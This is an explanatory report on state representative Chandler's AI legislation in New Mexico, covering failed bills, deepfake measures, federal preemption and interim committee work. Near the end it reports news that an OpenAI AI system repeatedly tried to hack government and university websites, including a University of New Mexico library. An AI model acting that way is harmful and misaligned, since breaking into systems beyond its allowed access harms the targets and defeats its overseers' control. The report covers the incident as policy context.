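In that case HB 60 died when the session ended at noon on March 22. Legislators had filed nearly 1,200 bills and passed 194, according to the Albuquerque Journal's *Which bills passed, and which failed, during 60-day legislative session* (2025). But HB 60 had cleared both of its House committees with 26 days left, and the House passed Chandler's paid leave bill four days after the Judiciary vote. A shortage of time is therefore a weak explanation by itself, and Chandler later gave her own.

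## What has she proposed and argued on AI since that bill failed?

On July 29, 2025, four months after HB 60 died, Chandler introduced a panel on AI at a meeting of the interim Science, Technology and Telecommunications Committee. In *Lawmakers debate how, and if, to regulate AI*, DeDios reported that she argued legislators have to protect residents' health and safety, and that this now includes regulating AI. The committee also discussed phishing emails and scams that use cloned voices, which are problems beyond the biased decisions HB 60 addressed.

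Shortly after her bill died in the legislature, Chandler said that the state should ideally be able to rely on the federal government, but she did not expect it to act. "In the absence of federal regulation," she said, the legislature had been "acting very proactively" for residents.

She had good reason to doubt Congress, which had recently considered stopping states from regulating AI. An early version of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's 2025 tax and spending law, would have delayed state regulation for ten years. Senate Republicans cut the delay to five years and added exceptions, and the final version left it out. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had joined 39 others in a letter opposing the delay, according to Source New Mexico's *New Mexico AG opposes U.S. House GOP efforts to restrict state laws* (2025).

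### Senator Soules's two objections

William Soules, a Democratic senator from Doña Ana County, asked at the hearing whether regulating AI was the federal government's job. The question is reasonable for the most powerful models, which companies sell in much the same form everywhere. Even so, California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for these models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New Mexico has much less leverage over companies than California, which they can't easily ignore.

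The objection is weaker against HB 60, which was mostly about how landlords, insurers and employers treat people in New Mexico, because states have long regulated all three. Soules's question also assumes that Congress will eventually regulate AI. Over a year later, Congress had still passed no law regulating the development or use of AI, according to *Policy Approaches and Risk Management for Artificial Intelligence* (Lopez, 2026), a briefing to the interim committee that Chandler chairs. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found members more willing to regulate but did not expect quick results. Chandler was right that waiting for Congress would leave a gap, but this doesn't show that HB 60 was the right way to fill it.

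Soules also objected that a "super long technical bill" would soon be out of date and get many things wrong. He preferred to fund an agency that could monitor AI, enforce the law and adapt more quickly. DeDios reported no reply from Chandler on this point.

HB 60 already did part of what Soules wanted, since it left the detailed rules to the New Mexico Department of Justice. But the department could not have changed the statute itself, including its list of covered decisions and the right to sue. Colorado's experience gives his argument some support. According to Lopez, the state repealed and replaced the law on which Chandler had modeled HB 60 two years after passing it, in June 2026. Political pressure may explain the repeal better than changes in technology, because a federal order had targeted the Colorado law.

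Even with an agency, the legislature would need to pass a statute setting out what the agency could forbid and whom it could punish. Soules's idea is best understood as an argument for a shorter bill and a larger budget, since the legislature would also have to pay for the agency's staff, and HB 60 had provided no money.

Other members wondered whether the attorney general's office was the right enforcer, and Senator Michael Padilla suggested an advisory group drawn from several agencies. These details come from Citizen Portal's *Legislators and experts debate AI risks, deepfakes and possible state regulatory approaches* (2025), an AI-written summary. It needs some caution because it contains an error about HB 60, which it describes as stalling on the Senate floor although the bill never left the House. Most of the committee said they were committed to working on a plan for the longer 2027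 session, DeDios reported, but Chandler tried again before then.

### "Big Tech" and a narrower bill

On December 1, 2025, Chandler and Linda Serrato, a Democratic representative from Santa Fe, moderated a panel at an AI summit in Albuquerque. Afterward, Chandler said she would bring back a pared-down HB 60, according to KANW's *New Mexico lawmakers plan push for AI regulation* (2025). She thought the first version had failed because it was "a big algorithm bill" and "the forces were out and about to try ..." She later said that by "the forces" she meant "Big Tech."

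Industry groups opposed parts of the bill, but both House committees approved it. If lobbying stopped HB 60, it probably did so between the Judiciary vote and the House floor, where members can let a bill die without voting. Chandler did not name any companies or describe what they did. State agencies had also warned about costs and vague terms, which could have worried legislators who never spoke to a lobbyist.

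Other speakers on her panel described similar trouble in other states. Michelle Lopes Maldonado, a Virginia legislator, said her attempts at "comprehensive" AI legislation had failed because her colleagues differed too much in their understanding of AI and comfort with it. Chelsea Canada advises states on AI for the National Conference of State Legislatures, which counted 100 AI-related measures adopted by 38 states in 2025. She said few states had passed comprehensive laws on consumer protection or data privacy, and governors had vetoed some of the bills that did pass. States were turning to narrow protections instead, and ten had adopted rules on AI in health care that year.

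This is fairly good evidence that a narrow bill is easier to pass. The reason is less clear, but it may be that companies lobby hardest against broad bills. They lobby on narrow bills too. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reported that technology companies were trying to write states' chatbot rules to exempt some of their key products.

Chandler said her new bill would focus on transparency, including making sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot. She said that "at a minimum" people, especially the young, need reminding that they are interacting "with a machine and not a human."

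A reminder like this is cheap to provide, and checking that it appears is much easier than checking whether a hiring program is fair. It would help someone who had mistaken a chatbot for a person, but would do less for a teenager who becomes attached to a chatbot while knowing it is a machine. The panel had discussed preventing chatbots from forming inappropriate relationships with children, which would require rules on how chatbots behave. Chandler's phrase "at a minimum" suggests that she did not think a reminder would be enough.

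### House Bill 28

Chandler filed HB 28, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act, on January 5, 2026, about two weeks before the session. According to the definition Lopez quoted, it covered engineered or machine-based systems that can "infer from the input" they receive how to produce outputs that influence a physical or virtual environment. Maldonado had recommended a similar definition at the summit, the one used by the Organization for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of 38 developed economies.

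HB 28's definition was broad. A system could have "explicit and implicit objectives," whereas the federal statute Lopez compared it with refers to objectives that humans define. HB 28's wording therefore more easily fits systems that learn patterns from data without anyone specifying each goal. It could cover a chatbot, a program that ranks job applicants and probably an email spam filter, so the bill's practical reach depended on which uses triggered its duties.

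The New Mexico Legislature published the 2025 substitute for HB 60 under a title that listed notice, documentation, disclosure, risk management policies and impact assessments. Chandler's promise to focus on transparency suggested that she would keep the first three requirements and drop the last two. Under a law limited to transparency, a hotel might have to tell a job applicant that a program had scored her, but it would not have to check every year whether the program marked down older applicants.

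Sandia National Laboratories had suggested this approach in 2025. It would have saved companies much of the work, but applicants, who would know about the program, would have had to find out whether it was unfair or persuade someone else to find out.

The Administrative Office of the Courts, the Regulation and Licensing Department and the Office of Broadband Access and Expansion analyzed the bill in documents dated between January 15 and 17, before the session opened on January 20. The bill did not advance, and FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act* (2026) shows two entries for January 21, "Not Printed" and "Action Postponed Indefinitely," and no votes.

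The germane rule almost certainly stopped HB 28. *AI Regulation in 2026* (Niparko, 2026) lists another AI bill, House Bill 22, with the same two markings, and the reason HB 22 failed is known. KSFR's *New Mexico AI regulation bill dies* (2026) reported that AI regulation was not a priority for Governor Michelle Lujan Grisham in the 2026 session and that she did not make HB 22 germane. HB 28 also needed her message to get a hearing. Its failure is therefore very little evidence of how many legislators would have voted for it, or of whether narrowing the bill had won over any of HB 60's opponents.

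### Deepfakes and House Bill 141

HB 22 dealt with sexual deepfakes, realistic fake images of real people. KSFR described it as Chandler's bill, but Legilist's *Artificial Intelligence Bills* names Michelle Paulene Abeyta as the sponsor. Chandler spoke for the bill and may have co-sponsored it. It would have let victims sue the person who made an image. It would also have added deepfakes to the crime of distributing sensitive images without authorization and made it a crime to threaten to distribute them, according to Niparko.

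Chandler told KSFR that a constituent was "aghast and hurt and very upset" after a friend posted images showing her face on another body. At the time, governments in several countries were investigating or blocking Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, because users had created sexual images of people without their consent. Chandler said she had not sensed that Musk appreciated "the need for social responsibility," and that somebody had to enforce greater accountability. But HB 22 would not have made platforms liable, so it would have put little pressure on Musk, even though it would have helped her constituent against the friend.

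House Bill 141, the Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act by Serrato and Torrez, went further in that direction. It would have required AI services and social media platforms to embed markers in images so that police could trace illegal ones to their source, according to the Daily Lobo's *NM AG announces legislation to protect victims of AI deepfakes* (2026). It would also have let the state Department of Justice investigate technology companies. The bill's text, published by the New Mexico Legislature, defined a digital signature as a cryptographic method of identifying who vouches for information. It also defined a category of synthetic content that identifies a real person, is spread without that person's consent, and is believable to a reasonable person.

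Serrato and Torrez announced HB 141 on January 15, 2026, after police arrested a New Mexico man accused of using AI to make child sexual abuse material, according to KUNM's *New legislation backed by NM Attorney General would create new penalties* (2026). The Albuquerque Journal reported that they also wanted stronger civil and criminal penalties. Torrez had backed a similar bill, HB 401, in 2025.

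The sources credit HB 141 to Serrato and Torrez, not to Chandler. Like her HB 28, it had "Artificial Intelligence" in its title and involved disclosure, but it was mainly about tracing harmful images and punishing the people responsible. With HB 28, Chandler wanted consumers to be told when they were dealing with AI. HB 141 also died, according to an online tracker of AI laws.

### Federal preemption

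At the December 2025 summit, Chandler said she had heard that AI companies were still pushing President Trump to bar states from regulating AI. "And the President is very amenable," she added. Trump had drafted an executive order to punish states that regulated AI, and he issued Executive Order 14365 that month.

An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. To preempt state rules, Congress has to pass a law that displaces them or authorizes an agency to do so. On August 26, 2026, Lopez told Chandler's committee that there was "NO PREEMPTION… yet." New Mexico could therefore still pass an AI law, but the order had made doing so riskier.

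Lopez directs the state's broadband office, which was waiting for federal guidance on $280 million from a program to extend internet access. He listed the order as a risk to that program. If the guidance ties the money to a state's AI laws, legislators will have to weigh Chandler's next bill against a large sum for a small state. Her opponents would then have a new argument that sponsors could not answer by improving the bill.

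The other risk is legal. The order led to a June 2026 policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, which said that state laws requiring changes to a model's accurate outputs can conflict with the federal act the commission enforces. A company might try to use that argument against a law like HB 60 by claiming that it had to alter accurate scores to avoid unequal results. Chandler's narrower approach looks safer on this point because telling users that a chatbot is a machine doesn't require changing any scores.

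### The 2026 interim and the next session

Chandler's interim committee, Courts, Corrections and Justice, took up AI after the session. The New Mexico Legislature's *2026 Approved Work Plan and Meeting Schedule* (2026) lists AI and data privacy among its topics, along with "legislation for committee consideration." The committee's last scheduled meeting was on November 6.

AI took up much of the August meeting. The New Mexico Legislature's *Tentative Agenda for the Fourth Meeting* (2026) scheduled a law professor to speak on privacy and consumer protection, and Cris Moore, the computer scientist who had testified for HB 60, to speak on surveillance technology and how governments buy it. KANW's *New Mexico judges working on statewide guidelines for artificial intelligence use* (2026) reported that two judges told the committee about their work on statewide guidelines for AI in court.

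Lopez ended his briefing by recommending that the state improve its capacity to govern AI, which was close to what Soules had asked for a year earlier. Limited capacity is a difficulty for Chandler because even a short transparency law needs somebody to enforce it. The agenda is good evidence that her committee was studying these subjects, but it does not show which proposals she supported.

News outlets reported in September 2026 that an AI system at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had tried to hack into government and university websites at least four times that year. One target was a digital library at the University of New Mexico, according to KUNM's *UNM is first known public target of rogue OpenAI hacking attempt* (2026). OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure*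 (2026).

Torrez and a Santa Fe lawmaker responded on October 2 by proposing AI safety measures, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *AG, Santa Fe lawmaker pitch AI safety measures after UNM breach* (2026). The proposals were not Chandler's. The headline calls the incident a breach, but the article's summary describes an attempt to reach a restricted record. HB 60 would not have helped much, since the system was not making a decision about a consumer, and neither would a notice to chatbot users. The laws in California, New York and Illinois, with their safety frameworks and incident reports, address the problem more directly.

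Chandler told KSFR in February 2026 that AI would be a priority in 2027 and that she would introduce legislation on "a whole litany of AI issues." She did not say which issues, or whether she would bring back HB 60's rules on discrimination. She filed HB 28 about two weeks before the 2026 session, so the text of her next bill may not appear until January 2027.

The germane rule will not apply in 2027, but any bill she gets through both chambers will still need the signature of Deb Haaland, the Democrat who succeeds Lujan Grisham in January.
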